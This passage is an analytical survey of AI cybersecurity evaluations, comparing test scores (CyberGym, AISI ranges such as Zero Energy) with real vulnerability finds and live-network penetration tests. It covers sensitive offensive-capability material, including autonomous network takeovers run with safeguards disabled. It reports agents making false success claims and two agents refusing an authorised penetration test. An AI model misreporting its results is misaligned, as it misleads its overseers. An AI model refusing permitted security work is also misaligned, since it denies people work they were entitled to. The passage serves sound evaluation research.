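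The teams' own counts don't all fit easily with the ranking. Team Atlanta claims three real flaws in C and three in Java, but one of those six is its SQLite find from the semifinal, which leaves five for the final. The fourth-placed team claims six on its website, FuzzingBrain. That is hard to reconcile with Team Atlanta's award for the most real flaws. The fourth-placed team also claims the most inputs that triggered real Java flaws, which could be compatible with Theori's award because several inputs can trigger the same flaw.

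FuzzingBrain triggered 22 planted flaws and six real ones, if its count is right. Trail of Bits (2025) also reports 28 flaws, but mentions only one that the organisers hadn't inserted. Teams with similar totals may therefore have found quite different numbers of real flaws. Zhang and colleagues credit every team with at least one real flaw, even Lacrosse, whose only counted success seems to have been on a planted flaw. These records are too uncertain for a rank correlation between planted and real finds to mean much.

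#### Different flaws and different repairs

The real flaws often differed in kind from the planted ones. Most of the real Java flaws made the program run out of memory or call itself until it crashed. Four of the ten real C flaws were arithmetic overflows, and only two were buffer overflows. The planted flaws also included command injection and access to forbidden files, which would usually be more useful to an attacker.

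Systems were also less successful at repairing the real flaws. They patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found (80%), but only 12 of the 25 real ones (48%). At the time of Carney's presentation, no team had patched a real flaw in C. One possible reason is that the mistake is hard to locate when a program runs out of memory. Another is that designers often based planted flaws on familiar mistakes with familiar fixes.

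The competition's logs can't show whether the same methods found the planted flaws and the real ones. The organisers collected the logs mainly for live monitoring and scoring, and teams chose which data to upload. Many of the real flaws are of types that fuzzers commonly find, so fuzzing may have found most of them. If so, the planted flaws that required a language model would be poor evidence about how the systems found the real ones.

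### Estimating the number of real flaws

Error seeding, a method named after the computer scientist Harlan Mills, uses planted flaws to estimate how many natural ones a program contains. Suppose that testers plant S flaws and that a search finds s of them, along with n natural flaws. The search found a share s/S of the planted flaws. If it found the same share of the natural ones, their total number is

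N = n × S / s.

With the original count of 70 planted flaws, AIxCC's results give

18 × 70 / 54 ≈ 23.

The corrected count of 63 gives an estimated total of 21 real flaws, so only three would have escaped all seven systems. Zhang and colleagues' 25 real flaws exceed both estimates. Putting 25 into the formula raises the estimate to 29, which would leave about four undiscovered across 24 large projects.

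The overlap between teams' findings allows a rough check that doesn't involve planted flaws. FuzzingBrain reports that other teams also found four of its six real flaws. Those teams found 16 of the 18 real flaws in DARPA's count. If they found two thirds of all real flaws, as they did of FuzzingBrain's, the total would be 24. This is consistent with the earlier calculation but probably has a similar weakness. The systems used many of the same fuzzers, so they would tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Both calculations may cover only the flaws that were easy for systems like these to find.

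#### Why equal findability probably fails

Planted flaws were probably easier to find than natural ones, perhaps much easier. The organisers placed every planted flaw within reach of a test program, and nearly half of them in a short code change. Natural flaws can be anywhere, and earlier fuzzing had already removed many of the easiest. The systems found 18 natural flaws, which implies a total of about 21 if they found both kinds at the same rate, but about 210 if they found natural flaws only a tenth as often as planted ones.

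A few planted flaws may have been harder to find than natural ones. Two in the file-transfer program curl required inputs that passed through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, and neither the fuzzer nor any team triggered them. But most of the other differences between planted and natural flaws made the planted ones easier to find.

Later results from curl also make the low estimates hard to believe. The AIxCC systems found three real flaws in curl, while its maintainers confirmed 41 defects from the 2026 batch of AI-generated reports that Stenberg described. Some of these may have entered the code after the competition, and others may not cause a crash that AIxCC could score. Even so, curl alone had far more confirmed defects than the low estimates leave for all 24 projects combined.

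The method also can't count flaws that the search could never recognise. AIxCC relied on crashes and similar signals, so the estimate doesn't cover most logic errors.

### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how well the same AI systems detect planted and natural flaws. The closest is *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), which tests specialised detectors and general coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, on known vulnerabilities and then on current projects. It doesn't include planted flaws as a separate group, and on the current projects it measures false reports instead of the share of flaws found.

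A direct test would use old versions of real projects whose natural flaws have since become known. Researchers would plant flaws of the same types at similar depths in the code, then give the same agents the same budget to find both. If the agents found 80% of the planted flaws and 20% of the natural ones, that would be some evidence for a correction factor of four, though only for similar projects and agents.

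AIxCC has released its challenges and a benchmark system, so researchers can rerun the part of such an experiment that uses planted flaws with newer models. Because the answers are now public, a lasting comparison would need new planted flaws and natural flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended.

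## Would test scores have forecast the unknown flaws AI found in production software?

Test scores would have helped forecast which of two models would find more unknown flaws, but not how many either would find. AI systems were already finding such flaws when the best models still failed most of the relevant tests, because a model that rarely succeeds can find many flaws if it searches enough software. The counts are also hard to interpret because a "finding" can be anything from an unchecked crash to a vulnerability that maintainers have confirmed and fixed.

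### From one flaw in SQLite to thousands

In autumn 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found a memory error in a development version of the database program SQLite. Google's engineers had narrowed the search by giving it recent changes to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related mistakes. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. According to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, existing fuzzing had missed the flaw, and Big Sleep's public tracker later listed more than 70 vulnerabilities in projects such as FFmpeg, curl and Redis.

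Scores on AISI's hardest CTF tasks would not have forecast Big Sleep's discovery of a flaw in SQLite. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, about half a year after that discovery. But those tasks require capturing a flag, whereas Big Sleep only had to trigger a crash and had a good hint about where to look.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues found 34 zero-days while developing CyberGym. Nine were by-products of agents' attempts to reproduce known flaws, which produced 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired version of the program. Of these inputs, 35 still crashed the latest version, and the researchers traced them by hand to nine distinct flaws that had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. The other 25 zero-days came from an open search of 431 projects, in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 ran in the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands. GPT-4.1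 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 7 distinct zero-days, and GPT-5 caused 56, from which they confirmed 22. Both models found the same four zero-days among these. When the paper appeared, maintainers had patched ten of the 34.

Irregular also found zero-days by accident while extending its tests to more realistic software. The test system reported two flaws in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and one in the JavaScript engine QuickJS. The maintainers fixed all three.

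In January 2026, the maintainers of the encryption library OpenSSL announced and confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, all found by the security company AISLE. These discoveries do little to show whether test scores would have forecast them, because AISLE uses its own system, which can run on different models, so the results can't be matched to any single model's score.

The flaws Anthropic's models found are easier to compare with test scores. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, with little or no prompting. In April, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands more. It also launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so they can repair their software before attackers have similar tools.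 The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold for these searches. They put a project and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, and had each copy focus on a different file. People chose the projects and checked the results, but almost never intervened in the search. Outside security professionals examined the most serious findings before Anthropic reported them.

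GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during testing. On FrontierCyber, it discovered and exploited a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and another in a widely used open-source database that let it run commands with the database server's privileges. It also found that a phone app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. Irregular was still reporting these flaws to the affected parties when it published the results. OpenAI describes other flaws found in sessions led by human experts, including a chain of flaws that let an attacker take over a computer when its browser opened a single file.

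| When | System | Unknown flaws found | Test result from about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Big Sleep | 1, in SQLite | No model completes an AISI expert task |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 7 in the open search | 9.4% on CyberGym |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 22 in the open search | 22.0% on part of CyberGym |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | More than 500 | 67% on CyberGym, later corrected to 74% |
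| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Thousands, mostly not yet confirmed | 83% on CyberGym; 73% on AISI's expert tasks |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Several | 38% on FrontierCyber |

The number of unknown flaws found mostly rose with test scores, but companies also put more effort into searching. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase came from better models rather than bigger searches.

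### Low scores and many targets

A test score is a rate, while a count of finds is a total. If a model has a chance p of finding a flaw in each target and searches N targets, the expected number of targets in which it finds one is

p × N.

Suppose p, the model's chance of success on each task or target, is 0.1%. On a test of 40 equally hard tasks, the model would score zero about 96% of the time (0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96), and the tester would see no sign of ability. But in a search of 10,000 targets, the same model would find real flaws in ten on average.

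The expected number of flaws a model finds is the sum of its chances of finding one in each target, even if some targets are harder than others. A model with almost no chance against most software can therefore still find many flaws in the weakest software. A CTF suite may not reveal this ability if all its puzzles are harder than the easiest real targets.

GPT-5's 22 zero-days are less surprising given that the 431 projects had 1,748 test programs. It found about one unknown flaw for every 80 programs, a rate of 1.3%, while GPT-4.1's rate was 0.4%. The rate was even lower for the nine flaws found as by-products, since CyberGym's main comparison involved more than 16,000 attempts if all eleven models attempted all 1,507 tasks.

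#### Using a score as the success rate

A CyberGym score can't simply be used as p, the chance that a model finds a flaw in a given program. GPT-5's score of 22% would have predicted flaws in about 385 of the 1,748 programs, more than 17 times the number it found. In CyberGym, the model gets a program known to contain a flaw, along with a description of that flaw, neither of which is available when searching current software. Even GPT-4.1's score without a description, 3.5%, would have predicted about 61 finds, but the model made only seven.

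Scores work better for scaling up a known result. Suppose a forecaster knew GPT-4.1 had found seven zero-days and wanted to predict GPT-5's total from the two models' CyberGym scores. GPT-5's odds of success on the test were 2.7 times as high, which would suggest about 19 finds, compared with the 22 it actually made.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a "reliable proxy" for real-world ability. Their data support the ranking of these two models, since GPT-5 found 18 flaws that GPT-4.1 missed and GPT-4.1 found only three that GPT-5 missed. That split would be very unlikely if the models were equally good. The size of the gap is much less certain because the models found so few flaws. GPT-5's true discovery rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6.5 times GPT-4.1's, so the close match between forecast and result was partly luck.

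Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz runs allow a second check, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each searched the same 7,000 or so entry points once. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 260 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity. Scaling that up by the models' original CyberGym scores gives a forecast of about 600 for Mythos Preview, which caused 595. Using Opus 4.6's corrected score lowers the forecast to about 440. Either forecast would have been useful. But this method could not have predicted the ten targets that Mythos Preview took over completely, because it multiplies Opus 4.6's count, which was zero.

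#### High scores and few finds

A high test score doesn't guarantee that a model will find many flaws in a particular program. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, but when it searched curl in May 2026, the maintainers accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities it reported. Curl is small and people had already examined it closely, so there may have been little left to find.

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% on Irregular's short vulnerability tasks but missed the zero-days that Astra found on FrontierCyber. Some of Astra's successes on FrontierCyber were themselves zero-day discoveries, so its score there can't be treated as a forecast of them. To test whether FrontierCyber scores predict discoveries, someone would have to compare the scores with what the same models later found in different software.

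Irregular reports no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI reports exploit chains against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's experts may have chosen more promising targets or guided the model towards them, or the two organisations may define "hardened" differently. A test in which the model works alone could underestimate what it finds with an expert's help.

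### What does a count of finds measure?

A confirmed zero-day can't be a memorised answer, so it proves that the model, with its scaffold and whatever help it had, could find that flaw.

A total number of flaws is much less informative than a success rate because it usually comes without the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 could have found its more than 500 flaws by succeeding in half of its runs or in one of every thousand. Its total also doesn't show that it is seven times as good as Big Sleep, which found 70, since neither total comes with the amount of software searched.

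Anthropic gives some costs for Mythos Preview. For example, several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. With more money, Anthropic could have run the same model on more projects and reported more vulnerabilities. Spending more on a single project would probably bring diminishing returns, because later runs would keep finding flaws that earlier runs had already found.

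The choice of targets matters just as much, because a count of flaws doesn't reflect how hard each one was to find. Finding a flaw in a well-tested browser is far stronger evidence of skill than finding one in a neglected project, which may take only minutes.

#### Crashes and usable flaws

Counts also mix flaws of very different value. Anthropic could report the same OSS-Fuzz runs as 595 crashes or as ten complete takeovers.

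Even the three discoveries that Carlini and colleagues describe in most detail are stronger evidence that Mythos Preview can find flaws than that it can attack. The first, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, lets an outsider crash a machine over the network but not control it. The second is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that years of fuzzing had missed. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical and expect it to be hard to exploit. The third lets a program inside a virtual machine write to the memory of the computer running it, which is potentially very serious, but Mythos Preview couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Finding these flaws was impressive, particularly the first two, given their age. The working exploits that Mythos Preview built for other flaws, including one that gave an outsider full control of a FreeBSD file server, are better evidence of an ability to attack.

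### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings in open-source software and what happens to them, which makes Project Glasswing unusually easy to check. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of a finding. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprint, so the company can't change a finding unnoticed. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for its Claude models on 2 November.

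| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet, so some of the 37,966 candidates may not be real flaws. The firms had reviewed only a sixth of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. The rest may not be confirmed at the same rate, because Anthropic gives priority to the candidates that seem most serious.

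The findings also didn't all go through the stages in order. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding. Anthropic had not yet reported many of the confirmed findings.

#### VulnCheck's criticism

The security company VulnCheck, where Garrity works, reads the ledger much less favourably. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 of the ledger's 7,349 findings as marked fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the rest of VulnCheck's breakdown: 4,866 that Anthropic has reported but maintainers haven't yet fixed, 193 that Anthropic hasn't reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

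(Poireault describes all the entries except the duplicates and withdrawals as validated. That can't be right, since many of them are reports that went to maintainers unchecked.)

VulnCheck's 217 and Anthropic's 629 are based on different definitions of a fixed flaw. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The ledger status probably lags because Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure period ends. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws by Anthropic's count and about 4% by VulnCheck's.

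The choice also changes the trend. VulnCheck reports only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, and says fixes have stalled. Anthropic's total rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 (the figure Garrity quoted in September) to 629. In May, the dashboard had listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, according to a message on the mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026). The share of reports with a patch roughly doubled in five months, even though the number of reports more than tripled.

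VulnCheck's criticism is stronger on duplicates, though not for the reason it gives. Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a second entry for one of Anthropic's *own* findings, and usually lists a flaw that others already knew about as withdrawn. VulnCheck argues instead that findings become duplicates when Anthropic waits so long that somebody else reports them first. Anthropic's definition makes the count of discoveries look worse, because duplicates make up 22% of the ledger and the full list of candidates may also contain many fewer distinct flaws than its total suggests. VulnCheck's figure of 4.4% is too low because it divides the duplicates by all the candidates, including the 30,000 or so that aren't in the ledger.

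The reports burden the people who receive them. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues since 26 October, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, ends its criticism with an advertisement for its own products. KIberblick has an interest too, since it runs a small AI search for vulnerabilities. That search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. KIberblick credits the high share to checking every finding before reporting it and supplying reproducible evidence. It is also much easier to keep in touch with 15 projects than with the 680 to which Anthropic has sent reports.

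#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It says on its dashboard that the number of confirmed findings is only one proxy for impact and that the number of patches is a more reliable one, though patches take time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck. By October, the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000. Its new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. VulnCheck objects that this moves the work onto volunteers, but maintainers have to request the scan.

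The ledger also omits some of Glasswing's results, because partners search their own products and don't have to publish what they find. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both suggest real discoveries, but outsiders can't tell how many of the extra patches came from Mythos Preview.

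Anthropic also directly connects test scores to real finds. It writes that models went from under 20% on CyberGym at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, and that as a result maintainers now get high-quality reports from AI instead of mostly worthless ones. The two changes happened together, but scaffolds and the checks companies make before sending a report improved over the same period, so the scores alone don't explain the better reports. Garrity, too, accepts that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities. The disagreement is mostly over how many of Anthropic's findings matter.

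The 629 patches are the strongest of the published figures because each one means a maintainer thought the problem was worth changing the code to fix. The models therefore found at least 629 real defects, though the maintainers may not have considered every one a security flaw.

### How many of the flaws do attackers use?

Another way to judge the flaws AI finds is by whether attackers exploit them. By 13 November 2026, companies and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 CVEs that year, over twice the total for 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed stable.

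VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attacks using two of them, or 0.45%. At the general rate of 1.4%, attackers would have used about six. Two or fewer would happen by chance about one time in 20, which is some evidence that attackers use these flaws less than others. But most of the flaws became public only recently, so attackers have had less time to use them. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a rate of about 1% for AI-discovered vulnerabilities from all sources.

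Other counts don't fit easily with a stable share. If the number of CVEs doubles and attackers still exploit 1.4% of them, the number of exploited flaws must double too. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that Cisco Talos researchers found a 105% rise in published vulnerabilities in a year, but a 37% rise in additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. These figures imply that the exploited share fell by about a third. VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue, which may explain the difference.

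Zero Day Clock, a public site that counts both published and exploited flaws, advises against dividing one count by the other. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the number of published flaws can grow even if nobody finds more of them. This doesn't increase the number of exploited flaws.

A low share of exploited flaws also doesn't show that the others were harmless or that the model couldn't have exploited them. Attackers need only a few useful flaws, and a flaw counts as unexploited if maintainers repair it before anyone attacks it, as Project Glasswing intends. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the rise to the rapid use of selected high-risk flaws, and think that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse published patches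 than to search for new zero-days. If so, the number of unknown flaws a model finds is a poor guide to the attacks it makes possible, and its success with known flaws may be a better one.

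## Do cyber ranges predict attacks on real networks?

A model that completes a cyber range can probably attack a weakly defended real network once it has access. Range scores don't show how often it would succeed or whether defenders would stop it. No published study appears to have tested the same models on both a range and a live network, so nobody can calculate a correlation between the two. The evidence from live networks comes from a study of 2025 models at a university, an espionage campaign directed by people, and several accidents during testing.

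### Isolated tasks and The Last Ones

AISI runs the same models on isolated CTF tasks and on ranges, so its results show what a range adds. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores from a suite of 95 narrow tasks. On the expert-level tasks, the success rates were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The four newer percentages are consistent with 105 runs per model, such as five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only three more runs than Mythos Preview.

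The Last Ones requires a 32-step attack that ends with stealing data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. The agent must survey the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out what a compiled program does. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

Published counts of completed runs differ because AISI tested the models more than once, and one model changed between tests. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the later figures.

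| When AISI reported it | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Later in 2026, first GPT-5.5 evaluation | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| Later in 2026, follow-up | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Later in 2026, follow-up | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview on the range, The Last Ones, but both differences could easily be chance. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still lead by six completions to three, or by a wider margin, about one time in five. GPT-5.4 was clearly behind both models on both kinds of test. It trailed them by at least 16 points on the expert tasks and had not completed The Last Ones.

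A long range can reveal differences that isolated tasks would miss. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and that success at one didn't affect the next. To complete 30% of its runs, a model would need a success rate per step of

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963,

and to complete 60% it would need 0.984. An improvement of two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. On isolated tasks of the same difficulty, a tester would need almost 500 runs per model before a gap that small reached two standard errors.

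The real steps aren't equally hard. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. If the steps were equally hard, those runs would have averaged about 12. Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps. The later steps seem to be harder, and a few difficult ones may determine whether most runs finish.

#### Realistic steps on a guaranteed route

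The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI design and build its ranges. According to SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, the company's experts base their scenarios on attacks that worked on clients' networks. The individual steps should therefore resemble those of a real attack more closely than a typical CTF puzzle does.

But SpecterOps calls its scenarios the "greatest hits" of such attacks, and each has a known path to completion. A client's network may contain the same mistakes scattered among thousands of machines, but they may not form a complete path. SpecterOps, which sells these ranges, gives no figures comparing models' results on them with results on clients' networks.

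Based on The Last Ones, AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. It planned harder ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intruders on individual machines, and defenders who respond in real time.

### Zero Energy

AISI published the first results from one of these harder ranges on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence authority, reviewed the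 design.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three domains, for the corporate, management and research parts of the business. Each has its own accounts and administrators, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and its administrators use a dedicated machine for sensitive work. Endpoint protection software watches each computer for suspicious activity.

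The agent started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for any of the three domains. AISI gave it only the objective of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. To prove success, the agent had to recover a stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password. That value worked like a flag, so Zero Energy still had a clear test of success even though it removed the guaranteed route.

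| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the network, but as Thesis9 points out, building a network is a different task from attacking one. A fair comparison would be with human attackers on the same range.

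GPT-6.2 Astra took over this network in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can do so reliably. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so the rate is probably higher. But because all 12 runs attacked the same network, they don't show that the model could take over 78% of similarly protected networks. Another network might lack whatever weakness made this one vulnerable.

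The models' methods may carry over to real networks better than their success rate. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where known techniques and a planted attack route were enough. Attackers on real networks need the same ability when standard techniques fail.

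#### The starting position

A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold.

Exploiting a configuration mistake is realistic, because real networks contain them too. But this one removed a barrier that AISI had meant to test, so nobody knows whether either Astra model would have got past it. The next version of Zero Energy will test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold.

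#### Missing defences and missing clutter

Zorz lists other ways the range differed from a well-run company's network. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one that isolates login details from the rest of the system, because they didn't work well inside simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Most importantly, no person or AI system responded to alerts, so the models could work for hours or days without anyone shutting them out.

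The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. A larger network could be harder to attack because it takes longer to search and has more false leads, or easier because it has more forgotten machines and careless employees. AISI calls a network without cloud services unusual today, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that would pass through a cloud provider.

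Other conditions made the test harder than real use might be, because the models had no internet access, no person guiding them and a limited budget. AISI therefore describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for this network, but a model that succeeds here could do worse on a network with a security team. AISI also thinks more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol where it failed.

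AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards. The range measures what the model can do for someone who gets past those safeguards or has permission to work without them.

#### Is Zero Energy a hardened target?

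AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to class both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of complete attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second criterion.

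The strength of that evidence depends on what counts as hardened. The AISI network that the models beat followed many good practices, but it had some protections turned off and an accidental way past its outer defences. The result is therefore compatible with Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any *fully* hardened target. A company with those protections on and a working security team would be a harder target than AISI's network.

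### The university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison on a live network, in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They tested AI agents and ten security professionals on a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. The university scanned for vulnerabilities monthly and had strict rules for installing updates. Each participant got an ordinary student account, and the researchers paid each professional $2,000 for at least ten hours of work.

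Lin and colleagues also built a scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to any number of helper agents, which can investigate several machines at once, and a separate module checks findings before submission. The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two configurations, one with GPT-5 throughout and the other with a mixture of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Both ran for 16 hours, but only findings from the first ten hours counted.

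Participants earned points for the severity of each valid vulnerability and for the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. The table includes Cybench results where Lin and colleagues report them. Places are out of 15, including the ten professionals.

| Scaffold and model | Cybench | Valid findings | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 2nd |
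| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 7th |
| Codex, GPT-5 | | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 11th |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | 14th |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | 15th |

The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. Three more agents found nothing: Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while surveying the network.

Cybench scores gave almost no indication of how much the scaffold would matter on a real network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent differed by 2.7 points on the CTF tasks, which would be one task in a set of 37. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent. Lin and colleagues expected the small gap on Cybench, because ARTEMIS adds planning and organisation rather than security knowledge, and a puzzle on a single machine needs little of either. A cyber range would probably have shown more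 of the difference, but they didn't run one.

The models' ranking on Cybench didn't hold on the live network either. With CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but scored slightly lower on the live network. ARTEMIS also did much better with Sonnet 4 as its helper than with GPT-5. Lin and colleagues attribute that gap to the strength of the models, but the better configuration also used several other models as supervisors, including Claude Opus 4 and o3 Pro. With so few runs, neither reversal is reliable.

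#### False claims of success

Of the agents' 41 findings, 27 (66%) were valid, compared with 69 of the professionals' 71 (97%). In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server had returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have noticed.

A range with an automatic check gives no credit for false claims, so its score doesn't show how often an agent makes them. On a live network, a false belief can waste hours of an intruder's time, and a security team that uses an agent has to check its reports. ARTEMIS's checking module reduced false claims but didn't eliminate them. With the same module, the mixed configuration was right 82% of the time and the GPT-5 configuration 55%.

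#### What the agents missed

Lin and colleagues gave the ARTEMIS agent hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. With hints, it found each one in at least one trial. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it. Without a strong hint, it often submitted a minor problem on the right machine and moved on.

Ranges might also miss an agent's difficulty with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave them control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which worked from the command line, missed it in the main test and reported lesser faults in the same product. The command line helped on an older server, where the professionals gave up because modern browsers would not open the server's page, but ARTEMIS got in. Neither effect would appear in a range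 that an agent can finish with typed commands alone.

The study also gives some support to ranges that guarantee a way in. All ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability giving system or administrator access, even though the university patched its systems regularly. In a large, varied network, a skilled intruder with an ordinary account may usually find one. But The Last Ones guarantees a complete route to the most valuable data, which may not exist in a real network.

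ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour in its GPT-5 configuration and $59 in its mixed configuration, compared with $60 for a professional. These were 2025 models, and current models would probably do much better.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The results therefore show what the agents could find on a real network when defenders did not block them. Defenders do not block agents on AISI's ranges either.

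### Attacks without permission

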